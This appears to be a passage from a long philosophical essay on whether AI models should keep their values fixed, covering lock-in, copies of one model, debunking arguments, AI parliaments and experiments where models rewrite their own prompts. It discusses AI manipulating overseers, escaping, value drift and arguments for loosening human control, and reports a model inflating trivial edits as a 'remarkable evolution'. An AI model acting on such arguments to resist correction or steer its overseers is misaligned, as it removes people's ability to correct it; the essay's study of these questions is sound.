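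Even if a machine had interests of its own, it would not be entitled to redirect other people's resources. A trustee has full human rights, but none of them lets him spend a university's fund on mosquito nets. At most, a machine's interests might entitle it to refuse some work, to stop, or to direct some part of its existence as it liked.

This reply is weaker for a machine that has no life outside its work. Keeping its purposes fixed then restricts everything it is and does, and no ordinary trust restricts a trustee that much. Designers might train the machine to be content with this, but its contentment would not count for much as consent. Elsa, in Ammann's example, is also content with the love of jazz that her cult gave her.

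Where the comparison to a trustee holds, it doesn't depend on how well people can check the machine. A trustee who has proved wise and honest for forty years still may not rewrite the will. So the argument supports a lasting restriction, but only on how the machine uses the powers people have given it. The people it serves can change its purposes whenever they like, and the restriction ends if they release it from the role.

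### Copies and power

People's values usually change slowly and in different directions, and anyone whose values go badly wrong has to deal with other people who disagree. Copies of one AI model lack this protection:

1. All the copies have the same weights, so an update or an argument that changes one copy's values may change them all.
2. The copies may act in a great many places at once, and some of what they do may be impossible to undo.
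3. A mistaken change in their values could therefore do far more harm than a mistaken change in one person's.
4. So people have reason to allow a machine less freedom to change than they allow one another.

Suppose a country has 1,000 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupt in a given year. About 10 will become corrupt, and the other 990 can catch them. Now suppose copies of one model do all 1,000 jobs, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a change that corrupts every copy. The average number of corrupt officials is still 10 a year, but if the change happens, all 1,000 are corrupt and no honest official remains to stop them.

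The same power makes fixed values dangerous. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s. He could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, the regime could have lasted indefinitely, because none of the copies would have needed to die and their values would not have changed.

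MacAskill is describing lock-in. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines this as civilisation entering, or starting to settle into, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Forethought considers lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as human extinction.

One route to lock-in depends on goal preservation. A dominant power could write a constitution and build an AI whose goal is to enforce it. The power could keep copies of the AI's weights in many places, so that no single attack could destroy them all. As later versions learned and changed, it could periodically reload the original to check that they were still faithful to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. If the constitution contained a moral mistake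 and later versions began to move away from it, these checks would restore the mistake.

Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and newer ones with better views replace them. He thinks the same may be true of morality. If people could design their successors, whether artificial or biological, they might give them the moral opinions of the day, and then nobody would have to force them to obey.

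A short period of control could be enough to secure a much longer one. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a power with stable values would have to take over everywhere and keep control to lock those values in. This seems possible to him only if an AI improves itself very suddenly, which he doubts will happen. He also expects any power that dominated Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever.

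The billion-year limit is not very reassuring, because a cruel regime that lasted a thousand years would be terrible enough. Hanson's doubt about a sudden takeover is a stronger point, but it applies to both sides of the dispute. If many AI systems with different values keep one another in check, a system with bad values is less likely to dominate the world, whether those values were fixed from the start or came from a later change.

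Forethought gives an example of a safeguard that would do more harm than good. In the example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently reduce the value of the future by 5 percent, by entrenching authoritarian control and reducing moral diversity. If a future without the world government is worth 100 units, refusing it gives an expected 99 units and accepting it gives 95. The numbers are invented, but a guarantee that machines will never change their values could do more harm than good in the same way.

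People who accept the argument about copies can reply that it is a reason to avoid anything people could not later reverse, which includes locking in a mistake as well as making a harmful change. Forethought suggests ways to delay lock-in or improve it, such as international treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and wide moral discussion before any permanent decision. For a machine, the equivalent is stability that people can end. The case for such stability is strongest while people have no reliable way to catch a harmful change before it spreads.

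The argument also depends more on power and copying than on what a mind is made of. MacAskill thinks people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might then make himself unable to doubt, or make himself want to obey his teacher and want to keep that desire. If he also lived for thousands of years and held high office, his fixed values would be as dangerous as a machine's.

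### Insight or fault

Archimedes would probably have taken a machine that condemned slavery to be broken. People who oversee machines today could make the same mistake, or the opposite one:

1. A machine's values may change because it has seen something that people missed, or because its reasoning has gone wrong.
2. Overseers who lack the insight may be unable to tell which has happened, since in both cases the machine reaches a conclusion they dislike and offers arguments for it.
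3. Accepting a fault as an insight could be catastrophic, while rejecting an insight usually causes a delay.
4. So overseers should keep the machine's values steady until they can tell the difference.

Dale and Saad study a family of philosophical arguments that would test overseers in this way. They ask readers to imagine a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has any reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply similar reasoning to moral values. Natural selection shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped people to reproduce, whether or not it matched any moral truth. According to these arguments, people's values are therefore unjustified.

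Some of these arguments apply to a single value, such as the wish for retribution or the habit of putting humans before other animals, and others apply to morality as a whole. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of them are sound, but Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound argument can change an AI's values.

An AI that can change its values by reading arguments could go wrong in several ways. Suppose developers train it to accept that favouring one's own species is merely a product of tribal instincts. It might then discard people's special concern for friends and family, because that has a similar origin. It might also apply the argument to its own values, since it will know that humans shaped them and that humans often influence one another by methods that have nothing to do with truth. It might even look for arguments that would give it easier goals, much as the child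 in the career example prefers the parent who always says "banker".

Hiding the arguments from the AI would probably fail. It could find them on the internet or work them out, and if it noticed that someone had removed them, it might infer that they were good enough to justify a change. Training it to respond to some debunking arguments but not others is also risky. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to a child in a strict religious home who sets her doubts aside until she can leave.

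Overseers would have trouble judging any of these changes. Carlsmith notes that people can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, but they can never check an ethical judgment that way. Researchers can record how moral opinion shifts and where people come to agree, but they can't observe whether the agreement is right. Carlsmith also suspects that some questions have no objectively correct answer. If a machine has to decide whether people may use pigs in medical experiments, there may be several ways to extend existing moral practice to the case. People may care a great deal which one it chooses, even if they can't describe their own method.

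Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for an AI to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much, because a wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who must not adopt a goal that would destroy her future but can make smaller mistakes if she eventually gets over them. They therefore want AI systems that resist these arguments by default and that people can still correct.

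This is a sound way to weigh dangers to civilisation as a whole, but it gives little weight to those who suffer in the meantime, as enslaved people did for a long time before abolition. If present treatment of animals is as wrong as some philosophers believe, a delay of a few decades in changing it is a serious mistake.

The main objection to the argument is that people face the same difficulty with one another. The plantation owner's neighbours might have thought he had lost his mind when he freed everyone he held. Philosophers have published debunking arguments for years, and some readers have presumably changed their values because of them. Yet nobody suggests people should keep their values fixed until experts can certify the changes.

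One reply is that people know more about each other's minds than about a machine's. The neighbours could ask the plantation owner what had changed his mind, imagine being moved by it themselves, and watch him for years. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that less human-like motives make it harder to ensure that a machine will behave safely in unfamiliar situations. The owner was also one man with one plantation, so if he had been wrong, others could have limited the damage. This second point comes from the argument about power, and without it, judging machines differs from judging people only in degree.

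People may also be able to learn to judge machines. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that excellent philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Philosophers could therefore grade AI systems on their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Developers could use the grades to train systems slightly better at philosophy than the philosophers, and those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

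The same essay describes a plan from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several AI systems that reason by different rules, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which rules did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the systems using those rules moral questions.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and admits that both plans could fail. A perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Rules that work in physics might not work in ethics, where a good reasoner who starts from the wrong intuitions may end up with views that are consistent but wrong.

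A machine might also reason well about ethics without acting on its conclusions. Carlsmith expects a superintelligent machine to know how people would want their moral ideas applied to a new case, but he worries more about whether it would be disposed to apply them that way. The cheesecake machine could impress a panel of philosophers with its moral reasoning and still go on making cheesecake. Overseers would therefore have to check a machine's motives as well as its arguments, and the case for keeping its values steady lasts until they can do both.

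### Before the checks exist

If people could check a machine completely, the comparison with a trustee would still apply, but the dangers of an alien starting point, a harmful change across many copies and an undetected fault would be much smaller. Those dangers so far justify stability only as a temporary measure. Carlsmith suggests how people could begin to relax it. They would first build AI systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that a machine should not kill people, escape onto other computers or lie about its motives. These first systems could then help people work out how to build and test machines they could trust with harder moral questions.

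Manipulation does not fit this order, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Even the early helpers may be able to predict and steer how people respond to them, and nobody has a clear account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The machine can't always settle the matter by asking people, because it may foresee that one wording of the question will get one answer and another wording the opposite, so its choice of wording would decide the result. This is especially awkward when the question is whether a change in the machine's own values was an improvement, because the machine could steer the people who judge the change.

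To avoid depending on any single machine's judgement, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a small test, developers could set up three copies of GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality, and show them a made-up finding that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. Under a unanimity rule, the parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

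The proposal tries to restore the variety that copies of one model lack, and it works only to the extent that the members actually differ. If each of three members has an independent 10 percent chance of falling for a bad argument, all three will fall for it once in 1,000 times. If they share a flaw because they are the same model with different instructions, all three could fall for it as often as once in 10 times. Dale and Saad also note that the parliament suits only decisions where it is safe to do nothing for a while, so it could not be used for driving on a motorway.

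A parliament that has trouble acting on bad moral ideas will also have trouble acting on good new ones. In a slaveholding society, one member might see that slavery was wrong but be unable to persuade the rest. Dale and Saad would let people update the members to correct such mistakes, but those people would first have to recognise that the lone member was right.

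## Arguments for holding people and machines to one standard

A machine that discovered a moral truth before people did would, unlike the plantation owner, have to wait for others to agree. Some philosophers doubt that this difference can last, because a machine with a mind as general as a person's could choose its own values. Other writers think the difference puts too much trust in people, whose descendants may come to want things that would appal us.

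### The freedom to choose new values

Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, philosophers at the University of Puget Sound, argue in *Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment* (2024) that two long-term goals of AI research conflict. One is to make AI safe by aligning its values with human values. The other is to make AI that does at least as well as people in all or many intellectual domains. Their argument is about existential choices, which transform who someone is as a person. It goes roughly like this:

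1. People can make existential choices, and some of these change what they value most.
2. The values a person has beforehand do not settle such a choice.
3. The ability to make existential choices is part of human-like general intelligence.
4. So a machine with that kind of intelligence could also choose new values.
5. It could therefore reject the values its makers gave it, and nobody can guarantee that it won't.

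Tubert and Tiehen call this danger existentialist risk, after the existentialist philosophers, who thought that people make themselves through their choices.

Tubert defends the second step in *Existential Choices and Practical Reasoning*. People always choose within a normative outlook, which determines what counts as a reason for them. An existential choice is a choice between outlooks. Suppose a surgeon is thinking of becoming a nun. Her present outlook gives great weight to the patients she could save and little to daily prayer, while the nun's outlook gives prayer the most weight. Any reason she gives for preferring one outlook already belongs to one of them, so on Tubert's account her choice is nonrational. Totschnig's machine changes its goal because it understands the world better, whereas the surgeon could still have to choose even if she understood both lives perfectly.

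A realistic agent would never choose as the surgeon does, because it scores every future by its current utility function. Tiehen thinks such designs lack something. In a University of Puget Sound announcement of the pair's next book, he says AI researchers often equate intelligence with rationality, as decision theory and statistics define it. He thinks this leaves out a non-rational element essential to human intelligence and agency.

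But if researchers can leave that element out, doing so is an obvious way to avoid existentialist risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. A machine with only the instrumental kind might still cure diseases, prove theorems and run companies, and that would be general enough for most of the people trying to build one. The third step therefore needs an argument that no machine could do all this without also being able to reject its goals. Such a machine would probably have to understand outlooks it did not share, but it is possible to understand an outlook without wanting to adopt it, as a novelist can when writing about a convent.

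Even a machine with the full human ability might never use it to reject good values. Gandhi was free to take the pill, and people who knew him could still be confident he would refuse. In *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with Tubert and Tiehen, Blackman says they argue that such a machine's values cannot be aligned with ours. That claim is too strong unless alignment requires a guarantee. Hospitals have no guarantee about a new nurse's values either, so they supervise nurses and limit the harm any one of them can do. Whether people could do the same with a machine depends on how powerful it is.

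Tubert and Tiehen are predicting what machines could do, as the word "risk" suggests, and it doesn't follow that people should let them. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that people should. They think an AI might become a subject with moral status of its own, and that strategies based on controlling and containing it therefore fall short. Starting from Alan Turing's idea of a "child machine", they propose that people raise a developing AI as parents raise a child, and gradually reduce their control over it.

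Parents who do this accept that the child will make mistakes. In *Ethical Machines?* (2018), Tubert argues that designers face a dilemma. They must either write ethics as a set of rules or value a machine's ability to make moral mistakes and learn from them, as children do. She finds neither path very promising. A child who experiments with lying usually deceives a parent or a teacher, but a widely used model could deceive millions of people in a week. Reducing control gradually would limit this danger, but only because people would at first control the machine far more closely than they control one another. Mossakowski and Grass would therefore treat machines differently from people at first and end the difference later, much as Carlsmith would, though they put more weight on what the machine might be owed.

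### Values that people make in hard choices

Ruth Chang, a professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, also thinks that people help to create their own values, but she doesn't think machines can. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that a choice is hard when the options are on a par, which means that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. A student choosing between careers in law and philosophy might face such a choice. If the careers were equally good, an extra £100 a year would make law the better choice. But a student who was torn between them would probably still be torn after the raise, so the careers can't have been equal.

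A utility function can't represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. If law and philosophy both score 50 and the extra £100 adds 0.01, law scores higher, at 50.01.

In a hard choice, a person's reasons don't settle which option to take. Chang thinks that she can then commit to one option, and that her commitment gives her a new reason for it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's example of someone who could equally well spend her life with Tom, Dick or Harry. By committing to Harry, she makes him the best person for her. If she drifted into a relationship with him without committing, he would still be only on a par with the others. On Chang's view, what people do in hard choices largely determines the values they have afterwards.

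If Chang is right, some changes of value come from commitment rather than from discovery or accident. The student's earlier values did not settle whether she should devote herself to philosophy, but her devotion is her own because she committed herself to it. However, commitment can decide only between options that are already on a par, so a slaveholder could not make slavery right by committing himself to it.

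In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that current AI systems are built on the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to the other, so they force an answer when the options are on a par. Her interviewer suggested that this would do little harm, since most choices are not hard. Chang replied with the example of well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and live in a particular city. None of these need be a bad choice, but a child who always obeyed would become the person her parents wanted. An AI that settled hard choices for millions of users would have the same effect on a far larger scale.

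Chang wants developers to redesign AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who can then commit themselves. A British public grant for AI safety research supports her work on such a design, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

Teaching a machine to recognise a hard choice may be difficult. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once can't identify options that have no common measure. One common method gives each objective a weight and adds up the scores, which always produces a ranking or a tie and so can't show that a choice is hard. Another method lists every option that no alternative matches or beats on all objectives. The list would include careers in both law and philosophy, but it doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones, because it would also include both a delightful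 job and a miserable one that paid £1 a year more.

Wang also argues that keeping a person involved is not enough in many settings where AI agents make decisions. An AI that dispatches ambulances might face a hard choice every few minutes and have no time to ask anyone. If it did ask, the person on duty might soon approve whatever appeared on the screen, which Chang would call drifting.

Chang and Tubert disagree about whether a machine could make a choice of this kind. Chang says no machine can exercise this power for us, however sophisticated. If no machine could exercise it for itself either, one major source of existentialist risk would disappear. But it is hard to say what would count as evidence either way. A machine could pick one of two tied goals at random, give it more weight and pursue it faithfully from then on. Chang would deny that this was commitment, because people commit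 by putting their selves behind an option. Someone who thinks a human-like machine would have a self could disagree, and the machine's behaviour might look the same whether or not it had committed itself.

Chang's advice about users' choices does not depend on whether machines can make commitments. A student's best friend can make commitments but still shouldn't decide whether the student becomes a lawyer, because that decision belongs to the person who will live with it. This rule applies equally to friends, parents and machines, so it sets one standard for choices about a person's life. It doesn't settle who should make a hard choice about what kind of assistant a model should be. That choice belongs to the people models serve if models have no lives of their own, but if they do, the rule would seem to give them some part in it.

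### Descendants as strangers

Robin Hanson grants that the values of future machines may differ from ours, and asks why people fear this so much more than a change in human values. Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, starts from three assumptions:

- Human cultures can change a great deal.
- Over the last 100,000 years, they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy.
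- In the next century or so, technology and the economy will start to change more than fifty times as fast as they do now.

So our descendants will probably soon have very different values. If culture changed fifty times faster than it does now, 20 years would bring as much change as a thousand years at the present rate. Many people alive today could then live among more powerful descendants who did not share their values.

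Hanson compares this with the story that frightens people most, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. The AI is made of metal and mathematics, the change is much faster, and one AI acting alone is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of people it no longer needs. He doubts that what the AI is made of matters much, and he finds such fast change implausible. The third difference gives older people some hope that their descendants would let them retire and live off their investments, but he calls that hope far from assured.

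In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson suspects that the rest of the fear has little to do with AI and comes partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly from a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. He also thinks that people would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them. If they can now see the next change clearly enough to stop it, they may go on to stop the one after that, until progress ends.

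Comparing AIs to grandchildren understates the danger that AIs will kill people. A grandfather may be dismayed by his grandchildren's religion or politics, but he doesn't usually expect them to kill him. Hanson replies that if culture starts to change very quickly, nobody should be too sure that their grandchildren won't kill them.

Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into two claims, that future machines will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people expect. He thinks Hanson has not argued enough for the first. Developers will train machines to fit into the human economy, but this does not show that they will have human-like values. Laws that protect people may also stop working once machines hold most of the power.

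Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously, but questions what follows from it. Hanson points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of the future. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad that nobody gave it different values. If a terrible mistake filled the future with creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we had not interfered. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether the Greeks themselves, after full reflection, would be glad they had left the future alone.

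Perhaps the ancient Greeks would have accepted our values if they had heard every argument. If somebody could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, a Greek plan to preserve slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson doesn't think reasoning explains much of how values change. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after hearing every argument, their example suggests that we would be horrified by our descendants too. That is a reason to worry more about changes in human values, and Carlsmith notes that it seems to call for more control over the future.

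Hanson has since moved some way in this direction. In more recent writing, he worries about cultural drift. He thinks the world's many small cultures have merged into a few large ones, so competition between cultures no longer weeds out harmful customs as it once did. His main example is falling birth rates. This makes his position more consistent, since he now fears a change in human values that has nothing to do with AI.

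Control over descendants can stop short of choosing their opinions. Carlsmith would leave room for any moral progress that people would endorse on reflection, and he points out that influencing who comes to exist is different from brainwashing someone who already exists. Still, he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with the idea of one generation steering the values of all the others.

### Where distrust stops

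In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith examines how far the usual reasons for distrusting a machine's values also apply to people. A common reason is that values are fragile. If a powerful agent pursues a slightly wrong goal hard enough, the result may be worthless.

For example, Ana might value pleasure of any kind, while Ben values it only when it comes from real life. A dinner with friends is worth 5 units to each of them and an evening alone is worth 2, so they always agree about how to spend an evening. Then somebody invents a simulator that gives people perfect imaginary dinners, worth 1,000 units to Ana and nothing to Ben. If Ana ruled the world and judged everyone's life by her own values, she would put everyone in the simulator, and Ben would think she had destroyed almost everything of value.

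Real people also disagree in this way. Yudkowsky treats a future of simulated experiences as having lost nearly all value, yet some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. The two groups tend to think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty.

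Carlsmith also applies one of Soares's arguments about machines to people. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of parts with no clear goal, so their final values will depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem much the same. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people at least start from similar values, and Carlsmith agrees that people are more like one another than they are like machines. But if even a small difference in values ruins everything, someone still has to show that people are similar enough.

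The same reasoning applies to a person's own future self. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion may shift her values slightly, for reasons other than learning. By this reasoning, she should distrust the person she will be tomorrow and trust only her present self to rule the universe. Carlsmith does not believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either, but he wants to show that their shared assumptions lead to it unless somebody limits them.

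Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that one agent will have unlimited power. People have never all wanted the same things. They live together partly because they share some moral norms, and partly because laws, incentives and the power of others stop any of them from ruling everyone else. So they don't usually need to know what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. On this view, AI is dangerous partly because it could upset the balance of power. Carlsmith admits that this is not very reassuring, because a world in which many machines competed to make staples and thumb tacks would have a balance of power but perhaps no people.

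Commenters on the essay, in a discussion that includes *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, offer other ways to block the argument. One argues that if it were bad for us whenever powerful beings with different values joined the world, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, yet a world of 8 billion people does not seem worse to live in than a world of 800 million. Another replies that this is because most people care about what others want, and dreads what would happen if 90 percent of people were sociopaths.

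If Ana also wants Ben to have what he wants, she will leave him his real dinners even when she rules the world, however different their tastes are. A third commenter imagines people who all want food for themselves and don't care about anyone else. They could still agree to build a machine that fed everyone, because each of them would be fed. A machine with unusual values might be safe to live with if it cared about people getting what they want, and a person who didn't care about that might not be.

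*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as human traits that could survive even a long period of careful thought. It would therefore be a mistake to distrust every machine and no human. But a designer who can't yet tell whether a machine cares about others has more reason for caution than someone who has known a neighbour for 20 years.

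### A person who could rewrite himself

The clearest test of whether the double standard is about machines as such would be the case of a person who became a machine. Fallenstein proposed this test to Steinhardt in an online discussion of MIRI's work on proof. Steinhardt had argued that people predict their own and others' behaviour fairly reliably without formal proofs, and had asked why AI should be fundamentally different.

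Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a working computer simulation of his brain. The simulated Steinhardt wants to become superintelligent to save the world, while keeping his values. He plans to make billions of changes to himself, most of them small, and checks each one with careful human reasoning. She expected that he would either make the changes and end up broken or with very different values, or work out how much confidence he needed in each change, realise that he couldn't get it, and stop long before the billionth. The only way she knew for a person to become confident enough in most of the changes was to use formally verified proofs.

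Her worry depends on the number of changes. Tiny independent risks add up over a billion changes, but hardly at all over the few dozen that Christiano expects.

Steinhardt did not think that the simulated brain captured their disagreement. He objected that MIRI's argument was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from checking software suggested the opposite. He argued that a program that modifies itself can choose changes that are easy to check. For example, it could sort all possible states of the world into a limited number of groups and list every way in which the new version might move from one group to another, which a computer can easily check. Fallenstein replied that this might work for the next version, but that the first program in a long chain can't examine the millionth, whose design it would not understand. Neither persuaded the other in that exchange, and nobody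 has been able to run the experiment.

Fallenstein held a human mind to the same standard as a machine. The simulated Steinhardt would start with human values and reason as people do, so the worry about an alien starting point would not apply to him. He would still need some protection against losing his values, because he could change himself in ways that no ordinary person can. A simple chatbot that could neither alter itself nor affect anyone but its user would need less protection. The fear of drift therefore applies to people as well as machines, but its strength depends on how much they can change themselves and how much power they have.

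The simulated Steinhardt could still pursue moral growth. He could try to keep the ways of changing his mind that he trusts, such as arguing with friends, while guarding against changes that came only from a faulty edit. After enough edits, he might no longer be able to tell the two kinds of change apart. He could then ask his friends to examine each new version of him and let them restore an earlier copy if he became cruel. Designers want machines to accept this kind of correction for the same reason.

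## What current models do when they can revise themselves

Nobody can yet run Fallenstein's test on a simulated person, but researchers have given language models some power to revise themselves. Most of these experiments change only the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation, and leave its weights unchanged. Few let a model choose between different kinds of successor, so few can test reflective stability directly.

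### Six models and an empty prompt

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and rewrite their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, discarded it or declared itself finished. If it adopted the draft, it left a message for the next version, which repeated the process. Runs normally stopped after 20 versions.

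Each model worked three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. Under "freedom", it had no assigned goal and could choose to do nothing. Under "happiness", its task was to make itself happier, and under "improvement", to make itself better. It could decide what "happier" and "better" meant.

Each Claude model declared itself finished in all nine of its runs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs to 101 versions, and the model still did not stop. The instruction also had an effect, though a smaller one than the model did. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of the 18 freedom runs, 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs.

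The Claude models also discarded more of their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72 percent, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o. When Opus stopped revising, it typically explained that it had tested the prompt and found nothing clearly wrong. People leave a working tool alone for the same reason, so stopping early is not in itself a sign that a model is protecting its values.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs, usually from the first prompt onwards. GPT-4o tended to write about accuracy and transparency instead of honesty, and kept doing so through about 100 revisions. No model adopted a value that favoured deception or power. However, in 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped all the usual terms for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Some of these losses may not matter much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended one happiness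 run with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This dropped helpfulness, but Sonnet's own tests showed no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version.

The values probably lasted because the same weights produced every prompt. Suppose a woman rewrites her list of resolutions every January and always includes honesty. This shows that she still cares about honesty, but not that she would refuse a pill that made her stop caring. Stroganov also asked five of the models directly about their values. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's answers. So models tend to write down values they already have. Editing a prompt could not have removed those values, so the experiment can't show whether the models would choose to keep them.

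### Whether the changes improved anything

Stroganov then checked whether the changes in the improvement runs had made the models' answers better. For each change in a sample, he took a question the model had used to test its new prompt and generated two fresh answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. The model, using the old prompt, picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and Stroganov counted a preference only if it was the same both times.

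| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o's changes to its prompt made no reliable difference in any of 20 comparisons, which ranged from its first prompt to its 96th. It described one edit as a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". Claude Opus did much better, but mainly when it went from no prompt to its first. The two Claude models made only six later changes in total, of which two were improvements, two made things worse and two made no difference. Across all five models, a first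 prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

Because the judge used the old prompt, this audit comes close to testing reflective consistency, which is whether an agent would approve of its successor. GPT-5.1 had chosen each of its new versions, yet its earlier versions preferred their own answers by 8 to 3, often because the new answers were wordier and less concrete. The argument that rational agents keep their goals assumes that an agent can foresee the effects of changing itself. GPT-5.1 often failed to foresee even a change in its writing style. None of the models repeated a test to check whether an apparent improvement was due to chance. A model that was equally careless about its values could lose them without meaning to.

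But the audit compared the quality of answers, not the values behind them. It also relied on each model to judge itself, so a model could have missed real differences. The exact percentages are uncertain because the audit ran each combination of model and instruction only three times. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Stroganov discloses that Claude, which did well in the audit, helped write the paper.

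The most important limit of Stroganov's evidence about values is that it comes from the text of the prompts, not from the models' behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the two did not match. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini started with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. The experimenter replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and the agent stored memories while working under it. Restoring the original description did not restore the original behaviour, because the agent still had those memories. To undo a bad change in the simulated Steinhardt, his friends would also have to restore more than his stated principles.

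### Coding agents that edit their values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) examines what agents do with values that someone else has given them. An agent running Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. It kept its code and notes between sessions but had no memory of earlier conversations. It read a short statement of values at the start of every session.

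Four of the statements came from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in opposing pairs. The "openness" statement told the agent to prefer bold changes to safe adjustments, while "conservation" told it to reuse proven approaches. The other two statements favoured self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For comparison, some agents had no value statement and others had irrelevant text of about the same length. Liang and colleagues ran each version ten times on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the puzzle game 2048.

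In the main experiment, the software restored the original statement before every session, so the agent could not change it. Across the six tasks, agents with the openness statement scored higher than agents with no values, and agents with the conservation statement scored lower. The statements also affected how the agents worked. In one task, drawing a polygon under strict rules, every openness agent ended up searching freely for shapes, while every conservation agent kept to a simpler method based on columns.

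Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon task and let the agents edit their statements. The average score of the openness agents fell from 571,927 to 557,242, and that of the conservation agents rose from 511,544 to 536,851. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages shrank by about two-thirds, from 60,383 points to 20,391.

The scores converged, but it is unclear whether the values did, because Liang and colleagues did not measure how similar the edited statements were to one another. Their preliminary reading was that most had become highly specific to the task and several times their original length. The statements may all have come to include the same practical advice about polygons, or they may still have differed on boldness while the agents found equally good methods in different ways.

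Even if the statements did converge, that would be weak evidence about the agent's terminal values, because its task was to get a high score, and boldness and caution were ways of getting one. The experiment does show that this agent would rewrite a statement labelled as its values when allowed to. In the main experiment, the statements stayed the same only because the researchers kept restoring them.

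### What models try to keep

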